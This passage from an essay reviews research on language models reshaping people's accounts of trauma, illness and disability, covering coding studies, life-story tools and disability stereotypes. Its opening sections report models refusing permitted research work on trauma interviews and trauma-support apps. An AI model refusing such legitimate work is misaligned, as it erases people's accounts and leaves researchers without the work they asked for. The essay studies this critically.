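If a model refuses to process an account, the entire account can be lost. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) tested models on interviews with 21 Black men who had survived firearm violence in the Washington, DC, area. The task was coding, which means attaching short labels to passages to record what they are about. Three Black women coded the interviews by hand, producing 41 initial codes that they merged into 11, including masculinity, feelings about retaliation and the aftermath of violent injury.

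The researchers then had Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B do the same job in 118 runs, varying the prompt and how they divided the transcripts. Software compared the machine codes with the human ones by meaning. On average, 71 per cent of the 11 human codes had a match, but only 10 per cent of the machine codes matched anything the women had written. The typical run produced about 3,000 codes, so even a high match rate is not very impressive.

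A code without a match could still be valid, because it might record something that the human coders had missed or thought unimportant. Llama-3.1-8B's codes included "Resilience in the Face of Adversity", "Rediscovery of Purpose and Meaning" and "Self-Awareness and Personal Growth", while the human list contains nothing about resilience or growth. This difference suggests a template, but when Zhu and colleagues checked some of the new codes against the interviews, they found enough support for the one about self-awareness and growth. The human coders may have paid less attention to growth because they were told to focus on violence, earlier trauma, retaliation and sexual risk, though they could code other topics too.

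The models refused 44 per cent of requests on average, with wide variation between runs. They ignored up to 65 per cent of what some of the men had said. The most common reason given for refusing was that descriptions of the violence were too graphic. Some refusals cited content that "promotes or glorifies violence", although the researchers had explained that they wanted themes for research. A racial slur that the men used without hostility almost guaranteed a refusal. The models also often refused passages about race or sex, which were among the subjects of the original study.

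Zhu and colleagues call the result "narrative erasure". The models were most likely to reject a man's account of how he was hurt, and they also penalised the way he spoke. An analysis of the remaining passages would make these lives seem less harsh, even if no model had toned down the wording.

The scores did not show this loss. Runs with more refusals matched the human codes about as well as runs with fewer, and the best runs matched all 11. A theme needs to appear only once in 21 interviews to count, so a model can find every theme in the group while missing most of one man's story. That may be acceptable in a survey of themes, but a summary with such gaps is useless to a man who wants help with his own account.

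Both Llama models are very small by current standards, and refusal rates differ greatly between models and tasks. The larger models that Russell and colleagues tested hardly ever refused to write fiction, but fiction prompts seldom resemble a transcript about a shooting. Large models have also caused similar problems. Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* reports that an update to a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro disrupted apps for trauma survivors. A complaint on Google's developer forum, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, describes refusals and "hollow boilerplate" even with every safety filter switched off. These reports rest largely on one developer's experience, and Google has since released newer models.

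If a model refuses to respond to someone telling their own story, that person at least knows something has gone wrong, but a researcher who runs thousands of passages through a model may never look at the ones it rejected.

### The defence that every summary selects

People also leave things out when they summarise. In *Analyzing Nurse Sentiment in a Dutch Regional Newspaper During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2026), the human researcher, who had studied the same material before, deliberately set aside the newspaper's portrayal of nurses as heroes. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reported a "health care heroes" theme. The paper treats this as a useful correction, because the theme was in the newspaper. A familiar template in a model's summary may therefore come from the source, and a human analyst may have their own reasons for leaving it out.

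Larger models can also do better than the small ones that Subbiah, Zhu and their colleagues used. *Topic-Aware Summarization of Lived Health Care Experiences* (2026), by Bilalpur, Hamm and colleagues, used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise 50 stories that African Americans told about health care. The summary on chronic pain says that some people felt nobody took their pain seriously. It ends by saying that many "continued to experience chronic pain, numbness, and debilitating symptoms", and adds no recovery or lesson.

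In another summary from the same study, the model wrote that "many participants" had stressed compassion in looking after relatives, when only one person had. GPT-4 and two human experts rated the summaries highly, but they checked them against shorter summaries that the model had made along the way, not against the original stories. They could not detect anything the model had dropped in the first step, so the high ratings need to be read with care.

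A blinded comparison, *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research* (2026), found that ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and human analysts agreed about equally well with an expert panel, but only ChatGPT-5 met the study's standard for being no worse than the humans. Agreement was highest on descriptive themes, such as difficulty getting health care. A model can name such a theme correctly and still lose what the difficulty meant to the person who faced it, as Copilot did with "barriers".

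The need to select excuses some omissions, but it is a poor defence of softening, positive glosses or refusals. Softening often saves no space, since "kicked out" is shorter than "identity disruption and emotional strain". A positive gloss adds words, and a refusal selects nothing. Whether the need to select excuses an omission depends on what is left out. A summary of the account about the shop could drop the nine years without changing the teller's framing, but dropping the hospital would remove the cause of the death and the person's reason for anger.

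Human analysts can also explain their choices. Psychologists often publish a statement of how their background may have affected their reading of other people's lives, and Subbiah and colleagues designed their comparisons partly to provide a similar statement for a model. A widely used model can also repeat the same omission in the stories of far more people than a single editor works with.

None of these studies reports asking the interviewees which parts of their lives a summary had to keep. Someone working with a chatbot on their own story can tell it this at the start, for instance by asking it to keep the part about the hospital and not to suggest that things have got better.

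## Tools that interview people and help them retell their lives

Interview tools collect a person's account, whereas summaries and rewrites start from an existing one. The tools' questions, suggested themes and order of steps can therefore influence how the person frames the account before a model writes any of it. Some of these tools are designed to record a life faithfully, and others to help the person feel better about it.

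### One session with StorySage

*StorySage* (Talaei, Hippler and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that interviews people and writes their autobiographies. The program divides the work among five agents, each a language model with its own instructions. Suppose the user is the invented shopkeeper whose brother died after a hospital sent him home twice.

An interviewer agent starts the conversation, choosing questions from an agenda. If the person gives a full answer, it asks a deeper question on the same subject. If the person answers briefly or skips the question, it changes the subject. Here the system first decides what matters, and it treats a short answer as a lack of interest. This suits some people, including a participant who liked how easily she could show which questions she did not want to answer. But a shopkeeper who says only "He died in March" might have said more if the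 interviewer had stayed on the subject.

A second agent, the session scribe, splits each answer into separate memories and labels them with dates, places, people and emotions. If it records the hospital's decisions and the brother's death as two memories, the autobiography may lose the connection between them, which is the basis of the shopkeeper's grievance.

The scribe also proposes follow-up questions, some about themes that connect several memories. The choice of memories can affect the answer. Asking what links the nine years in the shop with keeping it open now encourages the person to talk about perseverance, while asking what links the hospital with the sleepless nights encourages them to talk about blame. To avoid repetition, the scribe drops questions that closely resemble ones the person has already answered, so someone who has come to see the death differently may not get another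 chance to say so.

A planner agent groups the memories and writes instructions for each section of the book. The brother could appear in a chapter about the business or in one about loss, with a different emphasis in each. The planner also checks that every memory has a place, which guards against the omissions that Subbiah and colleagues found in summaries of long interviews. It runs whenever enough new memories have accumulated, even during the interview, so a draft about the shop may exist before the shopkeeper mentions the hospital.

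Next, the section writer turns these plans into prose. It receives the memories and the teller's own words, and must link its sentences to the memories they came from. It has instructions not to make anything up, but it still chooses the adjectives, the emphasis and the last line.

After the interview, the shopkeeper picks topics for the next session from a list and receives a draft to edit or comment on. A coordinator agent then prepares the new agenda, partly by looking for gaps in the stored memories. The gaps it finds depend on the model's template for a life story. If hardship leads to something in that template, the agent might treat the absence of a lesson as missing material, though Talaei and colleagues do not report this.

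### What StorySage's users noticed

Talaei and colleagues recruited 28 people through a freelancing website. Half used StorySage, and the other half began with a simpler system that followed a fixed outline based on McAdams's life story interview. Everyone had two 15-minute interviews with the system and read the resulting autobiography. Both systems ran on GPT-4o.

On seven-point scales, people gave StorySage a median rating two points higher than the simpler system for control over the interview, and one point higher for control over the writing and for completeness. Accuracy ratings did not differ reliably. StorySage's autobiographies were also about twice as long, averaging 1,064 words, and covered 33 memories instead of 14.

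Some participants nevertheless found emotions and adjectives in the text that they had never expressed. The section writer tended towards a positive tone even when given the teller's own framing. One woman, who had answered in short sentences, said "the tone of writing didn't feel like me". Another thought StorySage had written a better biography than she could have. Talaei and colleagues attribute the positive tone to GPT-4o's training on human feedback, but they did not test this or count how many participants noticed the problem.

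An automated check could easily miss words that a model adds to a person's story. Before the user study of StorySage, Talaei and colleagues had models play four public figures in simulated interviews. With GPT-4o, a judge model found support for 99 per cent of the claims in StorySage's autobiographies. But a supported claim can still contain an unsupported adjective. For example, "He kept the cherished family shop open" could count as supported because the shopkeeper did keep it open, even if he never said that he cherished it.

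Talaei and colleagues warn that models can bring unintended perspectives and tones into a life story and make it less authentic. They recommend content checks and human oversight. They base the warning mainly on earlier research, though their own participants' comments support it. StorySage lets people correct the tone by editing, but they have to notice it first, and Talaei and colleagues accept that editing does not solve the underlying problem.

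### Tools for reflection and relief

Song, Park and colleagues (2024) designed *ExploreSelf* not to draft sentences for the user, because they think the benefit of writing comes from putting the experience into words oneself. The user describes a problem, and GPT-4o suggests themes to explore and questions about each one. It can also offer keywords and comments while the user writes an answer, and it produces a summary on request.

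Their description of how the tool works shows how a question alone can steer a person's account. Jane, an invented retiree, had been looking forward to her freedom when her daughter asked her to look after a newborn grandson during the day. She loves him, but feels that caring for him has overshadowed her own life. The first question she chooses is about how she might fit her hobbies into her current routine, which leaves the childcare arrangement unquestioned. Later, she adds a theme of her own about her grandson, and the tool offers a question about which parts of their time together bring her "joy and fulfillment". She then comes to see looking after him as fulfilling rather than as overshadowing her life.

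Jane writes every word of her answers, but the question assumes that there is joy to describe. If the tool had asked whether her daughter had considered other childcare, Jane might have ended the session with a complaint. The assumption of joy has some basis, since Jane had said she enjoyed the boy's company and she chose the question from a list. But Song and colleagues wrote this scenario to show the tool working well, so it suggests what they consider a good outcome.

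The tool also has safeguards. The model has to name themes in language close to the user's, and people can ignore its themes and write their own. The instructions for the summary tell the model to stay close to what the person wrote, but also to highlight "notable progress", which someone in the middle of a chaos story may not have made. In a study of 19 people, participants felt more in control after a session of 30 to 60 minutes. All 19 used the tool, so some of that change may have come simply from writing about the problem.

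In *DiaryMate*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that suggests up to five possible next sentences when a person writing a diary entry asks for them. The suggestions are based either on the text so far or on keywords such as "tired" and "roommate", and a slider makes them more typical or more unusual. The tool used HyperCLOVA, an older model trained on Korean text.

Over ten days, 24 people used the model's suggestions to look at their experiences from several angles. But they also relied on the model too much, and often put its emotional wording ahead of their own, even with five sentences to choose from. This is a serious weakness in a diary, because the writer is usually the only person who can say what they felt.

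A third kind of tool gives people a story to read. In *Perfectly to a Tee*, Bhattacharjee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited 346 people aged 18 to 25, about half students and half online workers. Participants chose a negative thought that often troubled them, such as feeling that they had achieved less than others, and described their circumstances. Half then read a story that people had written for an earlier mental health programme, while the others read a version that GPT-4 had adapted to their situation. In both, a first-person narrator faced a similar difficulty and made some progress.

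Among the online workers, belief in the negative thought fell by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale after the personalised story and by 0.26 after the standard one. Among the students, it fell by 0.65 and 0.49, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The personalised stories did not weaken the emotion significantly more than the standard ones in either group. Both groups found the personalised stories easier to relate to and no less authentic, though some readers thought it implausible that a narrator had so much in common with them.

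The narrator is invented, so the story can't replace a real person's framing of their own experience. However, it does supply an ending to readers who recognize their own job search or loneliness in it. One participant valued having "a story that reflects mine with a happy ending". Others found both kinds of story too positive, especially when their difficulties were outside their control, and suggested more open endings. Every story ended with progress, so the experiment cannot show whether an open ending would have helped as much.

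### The same story in several styles

Restorying means retelling the same events in a different narrative form to find other meanings in them. The hero's journey experiments tested a single plot, while *The House with a Million Windows* (Kommers, Hemment and colleagues, 2026) presents a text-based game that offers several. The player, lost in the woods at night, reaches a house whose gatekeeper asks for a true story of up to 300 words with "a beginning, middle, and end". Asking for an end could exclude someone whose illness has no end in sight, although the game is meant for stories that feel unresolved. The player then confirms a short summary of the plot and rates how meaningful the story is.

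Inside the house, the player looks through three windows. Each shows the story as rewritten by Llama-3.3-70B in the style of a well-known work, such as one by Ernest Hemingway, Virginia Woolf or Edgar Allan Poe. The player can ask for changes and, after each version, see the rules behind it. Back outside, the player writes the story again in up to 500 words and rates its meaning a second time. The model doesn't help with this version, but the player can reread the three it wrote earlier.

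The rules themselves contain story templates. In the Jane Austen window, many of the main character's problems come from misunderstandings or hasty judgements, and questioning their assumptions "brings growth and resolution". That rule would make the shopkeeper's anger at the hospital look like a mistake. The Poe window calls for a narrator who sounds logical but is unreliable, which could hurt a patient whose doctors did not believe them. But the game presents these versions as literary experiments and shows the reader their rules, whereas an ordinary rewrite comes with no warning that it follows a template.

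Kommers and colleagues tested the game with 40 people in the UK and Ireland. Participants' average score on a questionnaire on narrative identity, which measures how far people use stories to make sense of themselves, rose from 4.55 before the game to 4.75 afterwards. The rise was about 0.4 of the standard deviation between people, and came mainly from questions about drawing meaning from past experience and about positive themes.

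The stories also became more positive, with average sentiment rising from 0.32 to 0.61 on a scale from −1 to 1. A second program, designed for literary texts, found more language associated with happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust, so the new versions were also more emotional. Among the 32 people whose stories were long enough to analyse, the new versions were closer to a typical story in how they introduced the setting and advanced the plot. Results varied widely from person to person, but a tool meant to widen people's choices may also lead them towards a more conventional structure.

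One participant, whom the researchers call Ahmed, wrote about managing a university football team. In his first version, problems threatened the team's harmony, so he stepped aside for his assistant, and the team won the competition. In the second, the trouble came from "individuals with egos who couldn't see beyond their noses", and Ahmed went on to a bigger role in the sport. He moved the story from the third of seven levels of meaning to the highest. The second version assigns more blame and ends more happily for him, and he wrote both changes himself. He may have come to understand the events better or just written a better story.

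The study had no control group, so it cannot show that the windows caused any of these changes. Writing a story twice, answering questions about one's worries and motives, or guessing what the researchers hoped to find could have had similar effects. One comparison group could write, play a game with no retellings, and write again. Another could read three versions in the same style, to test whether the variety matters. The study also did not measure how long the effects lasted or whether the second story was truer to what the teller meant.

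Ten experts in AI and narrative, recruited from the researchers' contacts, also tried the game and answered open questions. Many found the model's prose clichéd or overwrought, and some found it annoying or even offensive given what their story was about. Others found the errors useful. One said a wrong version could provoke readers to disagree and so "think more about what the truth actually is", and another described the final story as "very my own". These experts were used to analysing texts, so someone recently bereaved might find it much harder to read a false version of the death.

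Models can also stand in for people retelling their lives, as in *Can LLMs model meaning in restorying interventions?* (Kommers and Cunningham, 2025). In three simulations, models reproduced the finding that people see their lives as more meaningful after prompts based on the hero's journey. The models also responded to prompts based on other ideas, and the results were mostly consistent across several models. Researchers could use such simulations to choose which plots to test on people, but the simulations cannot show that a plot helps anyone, because a model may only be repeating statements about heroic stories from its training text.

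### A better meaning, or the teller's own

The tools differ in what the model supplies and in what they are for.

| Tool | What the model supplies | Who writes the person's story | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| StorySage | Questions and a full draft | The model, with the teller's edits | A complete and accurate life story |
| ExploreSelf | Themes, questions, keywords, comments and a summary | The teller | Insight into a personal problem |
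| DiaryMate | Possible next sentences | The teller and the model | Help with expressing experiences in a diary |
| Personalised stories | A story about an invented person | Nobody | Less belief in a negative thought |
| The House with a Million Windows | Three retellings in literary styles | The teller | New meanings in the teller's story |

Kommers and colleagues criticise tools such as ExploreSelf and DiaryMate for pushing accounts of past experiences towards positive conclusions, and for trying to change the writer's state of mind instead of the story. The criticism fits Jane's scenario fairly well but DiaryMate less well, since a tool can suggest the next sentence without requiring a positive ending. The game Kommers and colleagues made doesn't entirely avoid the issue either, because its players also reported more positive themes.

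People disagree about whether a tool should try to improve the meaning of a story. The argument for doing so is that the same events can support several honest interpretations, and the teller's first one may be needlessly cruel. For example, a woman who writes that she caused her miscarriage by working too hard may be wrong. A tool that leaves her sentence alone is faithful to her framing, but does nothing about a belief that may be false and is making her suffer. Some people who read the personalised stories were glad to see their situation differently.

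But a framing can include true claims. The shopkeeper blames the hospital for sending a sick man home, and retelling the death as a story about accepting misfortune would drop that accusation, even if it made the shopkeeper feel better. Some of the readers who objected to the positive stories similarly said that people cannot always improve a situation by focusing on what they control. The participant with visa problems in Yang and colleagues' study had the same complaint.

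The same person may want help finding meaning in an experience one day and a plain record of it another, and a model cannot reliably tell which from the account alone. If the person has asked only for help telling the story, a tool has good reason to keep their framing, because they may not notice a new interpretation they didn't ask for, and they can request one later if they want it. The woman who blames herself is a harder case, but a tool could question the medical claim openly in a separate message rather than quietly remove it from her story.

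### Ways to let the teller decide

None of the five tools begins by asking how the story ends. A tool that did might ask, "How do things stand now, and is there anything the story should not suggest?" The shopkeeper could answer that the shop is open, the anger remains and nobody should call this healing. The model would then have explicit instructions for the ending, and the teller could check the draft against them. This would be most useful when someone supplies only a few facts and asks for a whole story.

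Asking someone for an ending implies that there is one, so the tool needs to accept "I don't know" and "it isn't over" as answers. People also discover what they think by writing, so an early answer could commit them to a view they would otherwise have changed. Asking again after the first draft would reduce that risk.

Offering several versions shows that no single version is the natural one. But the versions have to differ in what the events mean, not only in wording, since five suggested sentences could all express the same gentle acceptance. The House with a Million Windows reduces this risk by giving each version different rules and showing those rules to the player. Goel and colleagues' trial tool went further in one respect by listing what each version had left out. Several versions take longer to read, though, which matters to someone who is ill or exhausted, and three polished alternatives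 could make the person's own account look inadequate.

A tool could also mark everything it adds. StorySage already links sentences to stored memories, so a similar program could show the teller those links and highlight any sentence without one. It would need to mark single words and phrases too, because an unsupported "cherished" can appear in an otherwise accurate sentence. It should also pick out emotions, causes and lessons the teller had not mentioned, and check each one with the teller before keeping it. Highlighting additions would not reveal omissions, so the tool would also need to list what it had cut or softened.

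Reviewing marked changes is more work for the teller than relying on an instruction to preserve their voice, but such instructions only partly worked in van Nuenen's tests. People given long lists of small changes might approve them all without reading them. To prevent this, the tool could leave routine corrections unmarked and ask only about changes to what the events meant. But it would have to judge which changes those were, and it could make the same mistakes in judging them as in writing them.

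## Illness and disability: the expectation of overcoming

People often want stories of illness and disability to end in victory. Charities favour stories of patients who fight, and newspapers favour stories of athletes who refused to give up. Disabled writers and patients criticised this preference long before chatbots existed. Their arguments help to explain what people may lose when a language model adds courage to their accounts.

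### The stairs and the person facing them

Stella Young, an Australian comedian and journalist who used a wheelchair, popularised the term "inspiration porn" in the 2010s. She meant stories and pictures that present disabled people as inspiring, often for doing something ordinary, so that non-disabled people feel better about their own lives. When Young was a teenager, someone proposed her for a community achievement award, and her parents pointed out that she had not achieved anything unusual. She also said that a positive attitude does not remove physical barriers such as stairs.

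The main argument against the overcoming story is that it treats a barrier as a test of character and leaves out whoever was responsible for the barrier. Suppose a student who uses a wheelchair graduates from a university whose library had no lift until her final year. "She never let the stairs stop her" and "the university took three years to install a lift" could both be true, but only the second shows the university's responsibility. The first also implies that another wheelchair user who dropped out lacked determination, when that student may have been unable to reach the books.

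The argument draws on what disability scholars call the social model. Callanan's essay on disability memoirs, *Legible, visible, conspicuous*, explains that in this model impairment and pain belong to a person's body, but become disabilities when society fails to provide the support the person needs. The model has critics. A lift does nothing for pain or exhaustion, so the model explains the student's trouble with the library better than it explains a bad night with arthritis.

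The American journalist Barbara Ehrenreich made a related complaint about attitudes to cancer in the essay *Welcome to Cancerland* (2001) and the book *Bright-sided* (2009). After she was diagnosed with breast cancer, she encountered a culture of pink ribbons and teddy bears in which some survivors called the disease a gift. When she wrote on a patients' message board that she was angry, including with insurers, other users scolded her for her attitude. Ehrenreich argued that compulsory cheerfulness makes patients hide their fear, leaves those who get worse feeling that they failed to think positively, and discourages questions about what causes the disease.

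Young and Ehrenreich both objected to framing that shifts blame from a building or an insurer to the person's attitude, so that anger starts to look like a personal failing. Copilot's summary of disabled academics' testimony similarly obscured what was to blame, though through abstract nouns rather than praise.

### Writers who choose pride

Many ill and disabled people nevertheless want to tell a positive story. Callanan, who is disabled, gives several examples. Simi Linton became paraplegic in a car accident at 24, and her memoir describes her joy at speeding through the Guggenheim Museum, which she calls "wheelchair-pleasing". Kay Redfield Jamison credits bipolar disorder with giving her "a different level of sensing and feeling and thinking". Esmé Weijun Wang, who writes about schizophrenia, is more hesitant to credit illness for her creativity but is grateful to have survived.

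Linton's story is happy without being an overcoming story, because the museum building suits her wheelchair and she has nothing to overcome there. A story can therefore express pride or gratitude and still focus on barriers.

Some writers also adapt their stories to readers who do not share their experience. Sarah Kurchak, who is autistic, says that non-autistic readers seem to connect better with a subject when the author adds anecdotes. She doesn't understand why, but supplies them for the readers' comfort, much as she would make small talk. Her memoir's title, *I Overcame My Autism and All I Got Was This Lousy Anxiety Disorder*, shows that she knows those readers expect a story of overcoming. Callanan compares such memoirs to assistive technology that disabled writers provide because non-disabled readers need it.

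### Three models pose as disabled people

In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral 8x7B to write social media posts as disabled people, then compared the results with what disabled people post online. Each prompt told the model to imagine being a person with a disability, or specifically with autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy or depression. The model had to introduce itself as that person and do one of six things, such as share the day's emotions or ask the community a question. Each model wrote ten posts for each of the 36 combinations of persona and task, or 360 in total.

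For the comparison, the researchers collected 1,250 posts from six Reddit forums, one about disability in general and one for each of the five conditions. Mixtral selected posts by people who identified themselves as disabled, and three human annotators then checked a sample of these.

A program that scores the emotional tone of words rated 96.4 per cent of Gemini's posts and 99.7 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's as positive, with Mixtral in between. It rated 53 per cent of the Reddit posts as negative and almost all of the others as positive. A second program found signs of moderate or severe depression in about 47 per cent of the Reddit posts, 4 per cent of Gemini's posts, one Mixtral post and no GPT-4o-mini posts. A sixth of the prompts asked for someone with depression, and posts from the depression forum made up a similar share of the Reddit sample, so including that forum does not explain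 the difference.

The researchers also looked for words that were much more frequent in one set of posts than in another, keeping only those that a standard lexicon links to an emotion. The table shows examples from this comparison and from a second one, in which the same models wrote simply as "a person".

| Comparison | More typical of models posing as disabled people | More typical of the other posts |
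|---|---|---|
| With disabled people on Reddit | share, community, unique, inclusion, love, journey, grateful, proud, strength, victory | job, pain, school, worse, doctor, hate, surgery, money, unemployed, suicidal |
| With models posing as "a person" | inclusion, unique, advocate, proud, strength, victory | career, productivity, adventure, festival, sunset, dinner |

The models did mention difficulty, and "frustration", "overwhelming" and "tough" were also among the words more typical of their posts than of Reddit's. But Bombieri and colleagues noticed that the posts tended to move from challenge through growth to acceptance. One of Gemini's autistic narrators finds loud noises overwhelming and needs quiet after social occasions, then says, "My autism gives me unique perspectives and talents". The post ends with a call for a more inclusive world. In an excerpt from a real post on the autism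 forum, the writer describes being "so close to a meltdown at all times" and wanting to shut down, without drawing a lesson.

This pattern resembles the overcoming story more closely than a high positivity score does, because it concerns the order of events and their consequences. It was mostly absent when the models posed as "a person". Those posts tended to describe a pleasant day, with yoga, pasta or a hike, in which nobody changed. Mentioning disability seems to have prompted the models to add a plot. However, the researchers illustrate the pattern with excerpts and do not count how many posts followed it.

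### Weaknesses of the Reddit comparison

People who post on disability forums are not a random sample of disabled people. Someone whose week is going well has less reason to post on the depression forum, so the 53 per cent figure is weak evidence of how disabled people feel in general. But the models would seem too cheerful even compared with a much happier sample. If only one real post in five were negative, GPT-4o-mini's rate of fewer than one in a hundred would still be far too low.

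The two sets of posts also had different purposes. The prompts asked for an introduction, and people introducing themselves to strangers tend to be upbeat. "Advice" and "vent" were among the words more typical of Reddit, which suggests that many people there were writing about a problem. Bombieri and colleagues reply that the forums' own descriptions invite people to share experiences and make friends, not to complain. Those descriptions show what the forums are for, but comparing the models' posts with real introductions would be a fairer test.

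Some of the distinctive words may come from the prompts. "Share" and "community" were the two words that most strongly distinguished the models' posts from Reddit's, and the prompts asked the models to imagine "sharing" experiences and "asking the community" a question. "Journey", "grateful" and "victory" appeared in none of the instructions, so they are better evidence of what the models add.

Posts by models posing as "a person" were also almost all positive, so the positive tone was not specific to disability. The models used more words linked to sadness when they posed as disabled people. Their generally positive tone is therefore separate from their treatment of disability, and only their treatment of disability supports the claim that they have a template for disabled lives.

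All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since released many newer ones. Bombieri and colleagues acknowledge that disabled people did not judge the posts. The models also had no source account to follow, as with other invented stories. If given a real post about shutting down emotionally, the same model might have kept the despair.

### Lives with no work or leisure

The study also found that the models wrote more about careers, outings and food when posing as "a person", and more about acceptance, advocacy and strength when posing as a disabled person. Yet "job" was the word that most strongly distinguished real disabled people's posts from the models' imitations. Many of the posts that used it were probably about losing work or failing to find it, but work was clearly part of the writers' lives.

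The prompts may again explain some of this. One told the disabled narrator to share experiences related to "your disability", while the matching prompt for "a person" mentioned only "your status". The other five activities were the same for both.

An ill person's story need not be mainly about illness. The novelist Jenny Diski, who had inoperable lung cancer, announced a cancer diary but bristled at adding another to the genre. Callanan notes that the resulting memoir is mostly about other things, including Diski's teenage years living with the writer Doris Lessing. An assistant that edited such a book to focus on the illness would remove most of what its author wanted to say.

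Praise can also accompany lower expectations. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which ChatGPT assessed two résumés that differed only in their disability-related content. ChatGPT often added overly positive remarks about the candidate whose résumé mentioned disability, while subtly playing down their experience. A check for only negative wording would probably have missed this.

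### Where the uplift may come from

Bombieri and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that preference tuning and safety measures cause the idealised tone, because raters and filters may treat bleak statements about disability as offensive. In *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people who worked on AI at a large technology company. One research engineer, who had a similar theory, called inspiration porn an "overwhelming problem" in the company's language models and blamed their "very strong baseline positivity", which was intentional. He had identified possible remedies but could not get them adopted.

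The same engineer described a different fault in a very early version of one model, which produced too many people with cerebral palsy and people in wheelchairs. He traced this to specific training data but never tried to change it, because intervening was complicated. One engineer's account is not enough to establish what causes inspiration porn, but it suggests that different stereotypes in the same company's models may need different remedies.

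### What disabled readers object to

Disabled people were pointing out these patterns before Bombieri and colleagues measured them. Gadiraju and colleagues held focus groups with disabled people for a 2023 paper whose title begins "I wouldn't say offensive but...". According to *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), participants found the models' text subtly offensive and reductive. Moharana and colleagues cite the 2023 paper among several that found familiar tropes, such as portraying disabled people as inspirational or as wanting a cure. The models of that time are long out of date, but later researchers have reused the findings and one of the prompts.

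In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) used a prompt from earlier work to have GPT-4o write short stories about disabled people doing a job or completing a task. They regenerated each story until at least two of three disabled pilot readers found ableism in it, meaning prejudice based on the belief that non-disabled ways of living are better. The study can therefore show what readers object to in such stories but not how often GPT-4o writes them.

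In one story, Emily, who is blind, feels "a sense of accomplishment" as the smell of coffee fills the room. A third of the readers who judged that sentence called it ableist, for reasons including excessive praise and low expectations. The stories were chosen because pilot readers had objected to them, but a majority of the later readers considered the story as a whole ableist in only five of the seven disability groups.

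More than 100 disabled people then compared two sets of corrections, one by GPT-4o and one based on other disabled people's comments. The researchers told them that both came from AI. Participants agreed with the two sets equally often, about 72 per cent of the time, but 44 per cent preferred GPT-4o's set overall and 23 per cent preferred the human-based one. Participants liked GPT-4o's clarity and consistency. The human-based set was at a disadvantage because the researchers had merged comments from several people, using GPT-4o to write a first draft that they then edited by hand.

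The corrections to a story about Emma, an autistic software engineer, show how the two approaches differed. GPT-4o toned down the praise, changing her "exceptional focus and pattern-recognition skills" to "keen focus and problem-solving skills". In the human-based version, the disabled annotators gave Emma a more active role. Her impressed colleagues had originally gathered to learn from her approach. In the revised scene, they are simply glad that she fixed the problem, and she offers to teach them how to do it themselves.

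Readers also complained that both sets of corrections went too far. One said that removing a mention of deafness weakened the portrayal of a character's experience. A reader from the mental health group objected that diluting such language "reduces the struggle of the people going through it". These changes matter more when the story is true. Smith and colleagues give "suffers from" as an example of subtly ableist wording, but someone who writes "I suffer from migraines" may mean that they suffer. A model that changes this to "I live with migraines" follows an inclusive style guide but removes the writer's description of the migraines as suffering.

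### Compliments that models hardly mind

Models can recognise the overcoming story as a problem when asked to look for it. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2025), 130 disabled people and four models rated 200 social media comments on ten-point scales. Disabled people gave the comment "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" an average toxicity rating of 9.67, but GPT-4 gave it 3.80. They rated a compliment on someone's fashion sense "even though you can't see" at 8.40, and Gemini rated it at 2.60.

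The gap was smaller for ratings of ableism. Across the ableist comments, GPT-4 averaged 7.73 and disabled people averaged 7.15. GPT-4's explanation of what was wrong with "You shouldn't let your disability hold you back" was that the comment "ignores systemic barriers" and puts the onus on the disabled person. Young made the same argument about the stairs. A model may therefore be able to generate the criticism of overcoming stories and still write one when nobody has raised the subject.

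Another 40 disabled people assessed the models' explanations, and many found them generic, clinical or judgmental. They wanted more warmth and more detail about actual lives. One suggested adding that disabilities sometimes "WILL hold us back. And that's okay!" GPT-4's explanation excluded this possibility because it attributed the limit entirely to barriers and circumstances. Someone telling their own story might want to say both that the office should have had a lift and that fatigue would have ended the job anyway. The models in this study are from 2024, and they explained short comments, not life stories.

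### Disagreement about pity and glorification

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) is a test for harmful answers about disability, built with help from more than 100 disabled people. One of its twelve categories, "pity and glorification", groups tragic and inspirational portrayals because both reduce a person to the effect they have on others. The test has 175 prompts, some hostile and some of the kind that disabled users send every day. The researchers ran them on Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4, and people with experience of disability judged the answers.

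Where the two judges agreed, they rated 17.5 per cent of answers harmful. Stereotyping was the most common fault. Two automated content filters caught only 1 or 2 per cent of the answers that people had labelled harmful. A developer who relied on such filters would conclude that the models had almost no problem with disability.

The judges agreed least about pity, with a score of 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The exact figure is unreliable because the category has only 11 prompts, which gave 33 answers across the three models. Kim and colleagues argue that the disagreement reflects a real dispute among disabled people, because the same judges, using the same instructions, agreed far more about physical danger.

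If people with experience of disability cannot agree on which portrayals are pitying, a developer cannot fix the problem with a list of forbidden phrases. Bombieri and colleagues similarly accept that one person may like being portrayed as a model of resilience, while another may find it disrespectful to their pain.

### Older characters and the word "despite"

*Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), a study of ageing, shows a related pattern in more recent models. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 wrote 594 stories of about 500 words on everyday subjects such as online banking and making friends. A third of the prompts specified an older adult, a third a younger adult and a third just "a person". Llama wrote the sentence in the paper's title. Margaret's interest in a new career seems like an achievement only because the sentence presents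 her age as an obstacle.

Other stories did the same thing at greater length. One Gemini story described a "familiar resistance that comes with age" before its character learned photography. In a GPT-5 story, the character learned to present with confidence "without apologizing for her age". As in overcoming stories about disability, the character wins against a limit that the model introduced, although nobody had asked for a story about the difficulties of being old.

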